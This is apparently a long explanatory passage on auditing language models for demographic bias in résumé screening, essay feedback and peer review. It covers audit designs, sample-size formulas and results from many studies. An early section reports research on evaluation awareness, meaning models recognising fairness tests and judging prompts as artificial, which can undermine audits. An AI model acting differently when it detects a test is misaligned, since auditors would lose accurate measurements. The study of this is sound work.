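Four copies of one résumé under four names are easy to recognize as a test. When Lukk had models divide $10,000 among appeals that varied only in race or gender, the median model split the money equally in 100% of the groups. When the appeals also described different circumstances, equal splits fell to 2% for race and 28% for gender, and the average difference between white and other names rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that tests with matching files understate the disparities that models produce in less obvious settings.

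Part of that increase may be noise, because groups of different appeals have a lot of random variation and equal splits have none. The noise does not cancel out because Lukk averaged absolute differences.

Vohra and Ravikiran designed an experiment to investigate the ties. They presented candidates in groups of four, called bundles, and used four kinds of bundle. Transparent bundles repeated one profile under names from four racial groups. A second kind repeated one profile under names from a single group and varied only an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. Disguised bundles gave names from the four racial groups to four profiles of different quality. Placebo bundles also used four profiles of different quality, but with names from a single group, so any "group difference" in them had to be a false alarm.

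The models tied all four candidates in every transparent bundle and every bundle where only the hobby differed, but never in the other two kinds of bundle. Ties therefore don't show that a model is handling race carefully. The instruction allowed ties, and identical applications deserve identical ranks.

The result may still be partly due to the models recognizing the test. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. The answers depended heavily on whether the question listed a fairness test as an option.

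| What the model had judged | Called it a fairness test when offered that option | Called it one in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent bundle | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighborhood differs | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised bundle | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo bundle | 74% | 5% |

Placebo bundles compare no groups, so their 74% result shows that the multiple-choice question itself largely produces the answer. The open question is more informative about disguised bundles, although a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Models also described the hobby bundles as fairness tests as often as they did the transparent ones. Every bundle of identical files therefore also looked like a test, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations for the ties.

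Research on evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, supports the same conclusion. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. The models scored a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Results again depended on the questions, and a set that worked well for one model could fail with another. Smaller open models did worse in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), where the best reached 71% and those with at most two billion parameters were close to guessing. Neither study tested whether recognizing a test changes hiring decisions, but an auditor can't assume that a recent model will mistake an artificial prompt for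 a real one.

### What a disguised bundle costs

A disguised bundle relies on balance across many prompts. The table shows the smallest complete arrangement, with profiles numbered from 1 (strongest) to 4 (weakest).

| | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| Bundle B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
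| Bundle C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| Bundle D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

The files within each bundle are all different. Across the four bundles, each group appears once in every position and once with every profile, an arrangement known as a Graeco-Latin square. Differences in profile quality and position therefore cancel out when the auditor averages each group's ranks.

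The auditor gives up the counterfactual pair in exchange. Within a bundle, a Black candidate may rank below a white one because of the name or because of the profile, so the auditor can't calculate a flip rate or a distance from blind for an individual file. The auditor can measure only the gap between groups, and opposite effects on different files can cancel out in that gap. The estimate is also less precise. With 150 disguised hiring bundles, Vohra and Ravikiran could estimate the difference between Black and white names to within 0.11 positions. They needed 750 bundles to halve that margin of error.

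Submitting one file at a time in separate sessions is often a better compromise for testing an ignore instruction, because it keeps the pairs exact and no session contains both copies. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open question about such requests, no model described one as a fairness test. When that answer was listed as an option, models chose it between 10% of the time (Claude Sonnet 5) and 96% of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro). But none of their prompts contained an ignore instruction. The auditor should repeat these questions with the instruction included, because it mentions race and gender and may make the request look like a test.

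### How many pairs an audit needs

When the answers are yes or no, only discordant pairs, those with two different answers, carry information about the direction of a gap. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the applicant with the white name in 953 of them and only the applicant with the Black name in 443.

If the names made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. One would expect 698 in each direction, with a standard deviation of √1,396 / 2, or about 18.7. The observed 953 is 255 higher, which is 13.7 standard deviations. McNemar's test squares this figure:

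χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (953 − 443)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

b and c are the counts in the two directions. Gao and colleagues subtract 1 from the difference before squaring, because counts are whole numbers, which gives 185.6. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. This statistic measures the strength of the evidence. The size of the effect is 510 / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

The test treats pairs as independent, but Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job posting. If answers about the same posting tend to agree, four pairs from one posting contain less information than four from different postings. With a correlation of 0.1 within postings, an auditor would need 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many pairs. Gao and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole postings, and their conclusions did not change.

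To plan an audit, let ψ be the expected share of discordant pairs and δ the gap the auditor wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the number of pairs is

n = [1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 5% discordant pairs and a gap of one percentage point, n is about 3,900 pairs. A gap of half a point would require about 15,700, because halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed. If random variation in the model's answers raised the discordant share to 10%, the one-point gap would require about 7,800.

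Showing that an instruction reduced a gap is harder than showing that a gap exists, because both gaps are uncertain. If the instruction cuts the gap from δ₁ = 2 points to δ₂ = 1 point, and 5% of pairs are discordant in both conditions, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(ψ − δ₁²) + (ψ − δ₂²)] / (δ₁ − δ₂)² ≈ 7,800

This is the number for each condition, so the audit needs about 15,600 pairs, or 31,200 requests. The formula assumes that results in the two conditions are independent. If the auditor uses the same files and names in both, the results will usually be correlated, and the audit will need fewer pairs. With a correlation of 0.5, about 3,900 pairs would be enough, each submitted with and without the instruction.

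Auditors need to compare the gaps with and without the instruction directly, because testing each condition separately can mislead. Suppose each condition has 1,500 pairs, and the discordant pairs divide 48 to 27 without the instruction and 44 to 31 with it. McNemar's statistic is 5.9 without the instruction, which is significant, and 2.3 with it, which is not. This difference in significance doesn't show that the instruction worked. The gap fell only from 1.4 to 0.9 percentage points, and the standard error of that change is about 0.8 points if the conditions are independent.

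Comparing more than two groups introduces another source of error. Morla and colleagues describe a mistake in their earlier draft, where they compared the range across six groups, from highest to lowest, with the difference between two identical calls. The range was about 2.4 times as large, and they interpreted this as bias. But the range of six random numbers is larger on average than the difference between two, by a factor of 2.25 for normally distributed noise, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from the number of groups. An audit of six groups should compare their range with the range of six identical calls.

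### Showing that a remaining gap is small

If the instruction seems to remove the gap, the auditor needs an equivalence test. Suppose the true gap is zero, 5% of pairs are discordant, and the auditor wants to show that the gap lies within half a percentage point of zero in either direction. The number of pairs for an 80% chance of success is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × ψ / Δ² ≈ 17,100

where Δ is the limit, here 0.005. The 1.645 corresponds to the 90% confidence interval. The 1.282 replaces 0.84 because the interval can cross the limit on either side, so each side may account for only half of the 20% risk of failure. With 17,100 pairs, the standard error is 0.17 points and the interval extends 0.28 points either way, leaving some room for the estimate to miss zero by chance.

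A study that finds no significant differences may rule out large ones for one outcome but not for another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found no difference between patient groups that survived correction for multiple comparisons. It showed that all differences in estimated pain were within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, but its first experiment could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about strong opioids.

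An auditor can test the analysis itself by planting a disparity of known size in the data and checking whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The planted gap therefore has to be as small as the gap the audit is meant to detect. Morla and colleagues' software detected a simulated model that subtracted 25 points from every Black woman's score on a 100-point scale, but the well-supported group differences they found in actual hiring scores were all below 3 points.

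Inserting a disparity after the model has answered also doesn't test whether the model detected the names. An auditor can test that by telling the model to favor one group and checking whether the audit shows a gap, although some models may refuse.

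## How models that screen job applicants respond to names

If names don't affect a model's decisions to begin with, an auditor can't show that an instruction to ignore race or gender works. In a large audit from June 2026, when prompts didn't mention race or gender, every model released since 2024 either showed no significant average preference or favored Black-sounding names and women. By contrast, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers favored white-sounding names.

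### Fourteen models and one set of applications

Gao and colleagues used about 6,000 advertisements for entry-level jobs, sampled to resemble those of the large US companies that Kline and colleagues had tested. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that a model would always give its most likely answer; temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. They compared 48,048 pairs of male and female names of the same race for gender, on 13 of the 14 models.

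The table gives the gaps in percentage points. Positive figures are gaps in favor of Black names or women, and gaps in parentheses are not significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Released | Yes rate | Black minus white | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | −2.12 | −1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | (+0.35) | +5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | +0.61 | +1.85 |
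| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | +3.01 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | (+0.16) | +0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 40% | +0.37 | (+0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | (+0.16) | +0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | +1.04 | +2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | +0.70 | +0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | 58% | +0.40 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | +1.04 | +0.63 |
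| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | (+0.14) | (−0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | +0.67 | +0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | +1.60 | +0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favor white names and the only one to favor men. Its race gap was nearly the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among human employers. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favored Black names, although the results for Gemini and Grok are not significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favored women, but Gemma's result is not significant after the correction. OpenAI's small models favored white names and men in 2023, favored Black names and women in 2024, and showed no significant race or gender gap in 2026.

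Differences in yes rates make the models' race gaps harder to compare in percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, so a name could not raise its approval rate much further. Its race gap in log-odds is about 0.26, roughly twice the 0.12 for Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama's gap is larger in percentage points. No later model favored Black names as strongly, in log-odds, as GPT-3.5-turbo favored white ones.

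Some models with no significant race gap still gave different answers for the two applicants in many pairs. GPT-5.4-mini approved only the white applicant in 871 pairs and only the Black applicant in 904. These differences nearly cancel out in the race gap, but together they give a flip rate of 7.4%, higher than GPT-3.5-turbo's 5.8%. GPT-oss-120b, which also had no significant race gap, had a flip rate of 11.7%. Some of these flips may be random, because answers can vary even at temperature zero. The audit can't show how many, because it has no comparison with repeated requests under the same name.

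GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applicants in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, although the prompt was the same. Gao and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is several times larger than any gap in the table. It does not invalidate the gaps, because each was measured within one run, but it suggests that something other than names can change a model's decisions much more than names do.

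### Why earlier audits disagree

Audits from 2024 and 2025 reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they gave models very different tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had five models write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. The prompt gave a first name, usually a job title, and at most one sentence about the applicant's qualifications. It didn't specify the outcome, so the model had to choose one based on little more than the name.

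Across more than two million emails, the difference between the highest and lowest group acceptance rates ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models. But GPT-3.5 accepted Hispanic women most often, at 28.2%, compared with 24.5% for Hispanic men, so ethnicity alone cannot explain these differences. Small changes in the prompt also changed the order of the groups. When the prompt didn't mention qualifications, the open model Mistral-7b accepted white women slightly more often than white men. When the prompt described applicants as "somewhat qualified", it accepted 42.9% of white women and 52.8% of white men.

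*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a simulation with retrieval models, which convert a job description and each résumé into lists of numbers and rank the résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job. According to the University of Washington, where the research took place, the three models favored white names 85% of the time and female names 11% of the time, and never favored Black men's names over white men's. These percentages measure how often a group was favored but not by how much, so they are not comparable with a gap in approval rates. The results are also weak evidence about how a chatbot would respond if asked to screen an applicant, because a retrieval model doesn't write a decision.

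The most realistic of these audits, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite pattern. The researchers obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and titles. They also replaced the applicant's college with one chosen at random from three similar Texas universities, so that it would not contradict the new name.

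Gaebler and colleagues had eight models summarize each application and rate it from 1 to 5 on experience, professionalism, fit and whether to hire the person. On average, the models gave women moderately higher hiring ratings than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. The racial differences were smaller in the two Mistral models. When asked to identify the applicants' race and gender, the models in most cases matched the intended group more than 90% of the time, so they could infer both from the applications.

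One of the eight was GPT-3.5, which favored white names and men in the audit by Gao and colleagues. The two teams may have used different versions, since Gaebler and colleagues tested one from January 2024 and Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. But audits of the same version have also had different results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found none but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

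Differences between the tasks therefore probably explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word decision about a short profile, mostly for corporate jobs, and GPT-3.5 approved nearly everyone. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a summary and several ratings of a long application to teach. They also tried GPT-3.5 without the summary, without the interviews, with reworded prompts, and with the name of a mostly white school district in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 still favored women and minorities every time, so none of these features can explain the difference by itself.

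In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. Their summary for VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports a third pattern, in which the models favored women but disadvantaged Black men. This does not necessarily contradict the results from Gao and colleagues, because their race gap combines men and women, and opposite effects on Black women and Black men could cancel out. Webster also found that the slower version of Gemini marked down only Black men, and only on the human-resources résumé, but that result was exploratory and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

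The audits agree more about gender than about race. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models showed significant bias against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in healthcare. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés matched to the profession, one with a male first name and one with a female first name. Each model had to pick one candidate, then pick again with the names swapped. All 22 models preferred women overall.

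A forced choice like this can make a slight preference look large. Suppose a model very slightly favors a woman over an equally qualified man. It may give both the same score when it rates them separately, but pick the woman every time if it has to choose one and always gives its most likely answer. Forced choices are therefore useful for detecting a preference, but a poor way to estimate how many applicants would gain or lose from it when a model screens them one by one.

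### When gaps in opposite directions cancel out

Preferences can also differ by occupation. In November 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Automating inequality?*, a study of models that write résumés and models that evaluate them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and randomly assigned a gender in each prompt. The average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

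Bias in résumé writing and bias in screening can reinforce each other. Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender from the résumés, a classifier could identify the assigned gender from the remaining text 81% of the time. A later screener could therefore respond to gendered wording that another model had introduced. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) describes biases that accumulate from the writing of a résumé to the shortlist and also affect recommended salaries. Bot Mutiny reports that asking for gender neutrality left much of the bias in place. The direction and size of the gaps varied by model and by whether a name or an explicit statement indicated gender.

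In *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar split using more than 14,000 invented résumés for the Mexican job market. They changed only the applicant's name and stated gender. Being a man helped in typically masculine jobs, and being a woman helped in typically feminine ones.

Even within one job, a group's average score may hide large differences between individual names. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared Indian surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, with other surnames. Across 14 jobs and four open models, it found no significant link between the type of surname and the scores. But for the same résumé, which lacked two required qualifications, GPT-OSS-120B gave Pooja Nadar 55 points out of 100 and Pooja Duraisamy 78. Both had scored 85 with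 the complete résumé. Nadar is in the protected group in this comparison, but other differences that were equally large favored protected surnames.

Roy and colleagues looked for these examples after seeing the results, and scores vary from call to call, so the examples do not prove that the surnames caused the differences.

The same audit compared 400 first names associated with five racial and ethnic groups in the United States. Roy and colleagues found 29 significant differences between combinations of group and gender, all in one of the four models tested, Nemotron-3-Ultra. For example, Nemotron-3-Ultra's median score for the same surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

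*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier stage, in which one model summarizes a résumé before another judges the applicant. Four models produced nearly a million summaries, each with three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The researchers told the models to use neutral pronouns, and almost none of the summaries included the applicant's name. The names barely affected the average length or tone of the summaries, but they sometimes changed the fourth sentence. For one applicant to a chief executive job, the summary emphasized "the ability to direct staff" when the résumé had an Asian woman's name and "staff management" when it had a Black man's.

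Nghiem and colleagues then had two models rate applicants' fit from 1 to 10, using 5,000 sets of eight versions that differed only in the name. To calculate the flip rate, they counted how many of the eight versions reached a cutoff of 6. If k of them did, the share of pairs with different outcomes is

flip rate = k(8 − k) / 28

because eight versions make 28 pairs. If one version passes and seven fail, the flip rate is 25%. If four pass, it is 57%. The table shows the averages, with summaries written by Google's Gemma.

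| What the judge read | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Flip rate, Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, those differences nearly disappeared, but the flip rate rose, meaning that an individual's result depended more on which version the judge received. An auditor who measured only the group gap would have preferred the second arrangement.

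Much of this instability has little to do with race or gender. Nghiem and colleagues also generated each summary twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name caused an unusually large shift in the fourth sentence, repeating the request under the same name also caused one. Changing the name seems mostly to affect results that were already unstable. An instruction to ignore race or gender could therefore work perfectly and still leave many flips.

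### Possible reasons for the change of direction

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo picked up a preference for white names from the text it was trained on. They think later post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, led models to favor minorities and women, and that better methods have since moved them back toward neutrality. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training in the published version of their audit, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). Both explanations are conjectures, because neither team compared models before and after post-training.

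*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared two versions of each of ten models, one trained only to predict text and one that had also gone through post-training. The models chose between two applicants with different qualifications for jobs in 177 occupations, and each résumé explicitly stated the applicant's race, gender and disability status. A regression then separated the effects of these attributes from those of the qualifications.

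Post-training made the advantage for women and for Black applicants about five times as large and more than doubled the disadvantage for disabled applicants. This is the best evidence that post-training contributes to the current pattern, but it doesn't support the whole explanation. The versions without post-training already slightly favored women and Black applicants, so post-training strengthened an existing preference rather than reversing one. The tests also used newer models than GPT-3.5-turbo and stated applicants' attributes directly, which may affect models differently from names.

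Most of the fivefold increase in the demographic effects may have come from the models starting to respond to résumés at all, rather than from a change specific to race and gender. Before post-training, qualifications had almost no effect on the models' choices, which were close to random. Post-training made the effects of qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to those effects, the advantages for women and Black applicants grew by between 10% and about 50% (calculated from the published figures).

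As further evidence of a common cause in post-training, Gao and colleagues cite a tendency for models that favor Black names to also favor women. The correlation between the two gaps in their table is about 0.3, but it falls to about zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women and no significant race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black names and only a modest one for women. If post-training is responsible, it seems to have affected the race and gender gaps separately.

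The claim that models have since moved toward neutrality rests mainly on GPT-5.4-mini. GLM-5.1, released a month later, had the second-largest preference for Black names in the table. The change between generations is also uncertain, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the audit, and Gaebler and colleagues found that a later version of it favored minorities on another task. The data clearly show that recent models rarely favor white names on this task, but not when or why that changed, or that models before 2024 generally favored them.

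### How large the effect is in current models

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the four models from 2026 had race gaps of 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points and gender gaps of 0.1 to 0.7. The largest race gap means that 16 more Black applicants than white ones would pass the screening per 1,000 of each. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant difference in any of their 36 comparisons with five current models. The effects are easier to see when models choose between two applicants. Wang, Shen and Thaler found an average advantage for women in models with post-training, equivalent to choosing a woman over an equally qualified man about 53% of the time. Between a Black and a white applicant with equal qualifications, a model would choose the Black applicant about 52% of the time.

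These averages come from short or standardized prompts. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps after adding realistic details about the company. Nemotron-3-Ultra's results show that one current model may respond strongly to names when others tested the same way do not. Having a person make the final decision may not remove a model's bias either. In another experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job candidates with or without suggestions from a simulated AI system. They showed little bias on their own but adopted the system's biases when they saw its suggestions.

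The smaller the gap, the more pairs an auditor needs to test an ignore instruction. GLM-5.1 has a race gap of 1.6 points. Using the formula for comparing two conditions, and assuming the flip rate stays the same, an auditor would need about 3,600 pairs with the instruction and 3,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the instruction had eliminated this gap. For GPT-5.4-mini's gap of 0.14 points, the auditor would need about 600,000 pairs in each condition. Auditors testing whether a model follows the instruction therefore need either a model, job and prompt for which names make a substantial difference, or a more sensitive measure such as log-odds.

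## How models that grade student work respond to names and labels

Most of the hiring audits asked models for a single word or a rating. A model that grades an essay returns a score and often writes comments on what to improve. The comments can change while the score stays the same.

Essays also limit what a name-substitution audit can test. An auditor can put Emily's name on John's essay, but the vocabulary, grammar and examples are still John's. If a model responds only to those, it will treat both versions the same and the audit will find nothing.

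### Signs of background in the writing

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested how much GPT-4o could infer about a student from an essay alone. They used 5,592 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 from PERSUADE, a public collection that records each writer's gender and first language. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay from 1 to 6.

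GPT-4o gave a definite answer about the writer's gender for only 8% of the essays, and about 92% of those answers were right. It gave a definite answer about first language for 99% of the essays, with an average accuracy of 82%. Always answering "native" would have been more accurate, because native speakers wrote 90% of the essays. The essays on distance learning are better evidence that GPT-4o can infer first language. A quarter of those writers were not native speakers, and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time.

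When GPT-4o had correctly identified the writer's language background, its scores differed from the human raters' scores by an average of 0.21 points more for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it had guessed wrong or answered "uncertain", its errors were nearly equal for the two groups. Gender made little difference either way.

This doesn't show that recognizing a non-native speaker causes worse scoring. The essays GPT-4o recognized probably had the most obvious signs of a second language, and such essays may be harder to score whatever the model infers about the writer. The 0.21 points also measure the size of the errors, not their direction, so non-native speakers did not necessarily get lower marks. On at least two of the six essay topics, native speakers had the larger errors.

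*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) found that a model consistently scored one language group higher than another. Gayed trained Google's open model Gemma 3 on 480 essays with human scores, then had it score 12,100 others from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Human raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, native speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a five-point scale, than native speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The model put 52% of the European group's low-band essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

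The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain this. Korean speakers had written 56 of them and Spanish speakers 52, but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed leaves two explanations open. The bands are wide, so the European group's essays may have been better than others in the same band, or the model may respond to features of their English that the scoring guide doesn't reward. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a 2012 study in which an older automated grader, e-rater, erred in the opposite direction and tended to inflate the TOEFL scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

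### How labels and names change the comments

*Marked Pedagogies*, by Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), is the most detailed study of models' comments on student work. The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders from the PERSUADE corpus. The prompt told the model to act as a middle school English teacher and write feedback that would "best address the student's needs". Some prompts also included a label, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is female". Other labels described achievement, motivation, a learning disability or status as an English learner. Each model received each essay once without a label and, by The Hechinger Report's count, 12 more times with different labels.

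To find out what had changed, Tan and colleagues compared how often each word appeared under two labels, such as "Black" and "White". For a word w, they calculated

δ_w = ln(odds of w under the first label) − ln(odds of w under the second label)

and divided δ_w by its standard error to get a z-score. They adjusted the estimates so that rare words would not produce extreme values. They then kept words with a z-score beyond ±1.96 and at least 30 occurrences, removed words about the essay topic, and listed the 20 strongest for each label among those that were significant for more than one model.

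The lists differ in ways that match stereotypes. Comments for Black students contained more praise, more words such as "powerful", and more appeals to "leadership" and shared experience. Comments for Hispanic students more often mentioned English, grammar and family. White students got more advice about claims and evidence. Comments for girls more often contained statements that the model "loved" or "appreciated" something, while boys got more requests for detail. One comment that GPT-4o wrote for a Hispanic student gave "family responsibilities" as an example of something that might compete with community service.

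Tan and colleagues also measured the share of words in each set of comments that came from a label's list. The table's figures for labeled essays are the average for unlabeled essays plus the changes they estimated.

| Word list | No label | With that label | With the contrasting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
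| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | – |

Some of the increase in the third column is automatic, because the researchers chose words that were more common under a label and then counted them in the same comments. The increases for students labeled White don't have this problem, and they suggest that mentioning any race leads a model to write more about identity. The word lists for race and gender also depended on the assignment. When Tan and colleagues analyzed the community-service and Mars essays separately, only 24% to 38% of the top words for these labels overlapped, although many of the others were near-synonyms.

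They then replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Black names raised the share of words from the "Black" list, and names that were not white or not male slightly raised the shares from the "learning disability" and "unmotivated" lists. These effects were smaller and less consistent than the labels' effects, and often noisy. Models may give less weight to a name than to an explicit label, or may not infer race from a name in a long prompt, as Tonneau and colleagues found with requests for advice.

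The labels matter in practice because a model can receive them even if no teacher types them in. School software often stores a student's demographic details, test scores and disability status, and Tan and colleagues warn that a feedback tool connected to it may pass this information to the model. Their prompt invited the models to adapt to the student and did not tell them to ignore the labels, so the study shows what models do with labels when asked to personalize, not whether they can disregard them when told to. It also used older models, as Sparks (2026) notes in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*.

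Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, included some newer ones. Their prompts gave several signs of gender at once: the essay came from John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school. They converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how far apart two embeddings were:

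distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. The signs of gender changed the feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B, but had no detectable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. When Du and colleagues instead swapped gendered words within the essays, such as "he" and "she", all six models' feedback shifted if male words became female. The reverse swap had no clear effect.

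Some of this shift may have nothing to do with bias, because repeating a changed word moves the embedding even if the advice is the same. For example, when one swap turned "Seagoing Cowboys" into "Seagoing Cowgirls", GPT-4o mini's feedback mentioned cowgirls. Du and colleagues also read samples of the feedback and concluded that girls got more directive advice, but the difference they measured was slight. On their measure of language that leaves choices to the student, GPT-4o mini's feedback scored 28 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex.

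### What happens to the scores

There is less evidence about whether names alone change essay scores. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) cites one study that swapped names from different ethnic groups in the essays used to train scoring models and found no apparent effect. It suggests that a single name may carry too little information to affect the score.

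In an early experiment with ChatGPT, described by Mishra (2023) in *BAIS*, Warr, Oster and Isaac submitted identical student writing with different descriptions of the student. Scores for students labeled Black and White did not differ significantly, but prompts that mentioned race produced higher scores overall than a control prompt. Scores differed substantially between students described as poor or attending public schools and affluent students at elite private schools. Warr and colleagues interpreted these gaps as implicit racial bias, but that is uncertain because a model could respond to wealth or schooling without connecting either to race. ChatGPT has also changed a great deal since 2023.

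A much larger experiment tested peer review, in which scientists judge a paper before a journal publishes it. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers that a leading journal had recently published. They combined each paper with 40 author names and four universities, and also submitted a blind version without an author. They collected 402,500 responses.

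Deleting the names was not enough to make the papers anonymous. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten, so Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. A teacher who removes a student's name may face a similar problem if the essay describes the student's family or neighborhood.

An audit needs a blind version to detect the effect of adding an author, which raised the editor's quality scores by about 1.3% and the reviewer's by about 1.0%. Adding an author also lowered the share of papers the reviewer recommended rejecting by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the overall 6.7% rate.

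The estimate for rejections is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, because only 500 of the 80,500 responses to each prompt came from the blind version. If rejections were spread evenly across the ten papers, 1.7 points would be less than 1.5 standard errors. The evidence would be stronger if rejections were concentrated on one or two papers.

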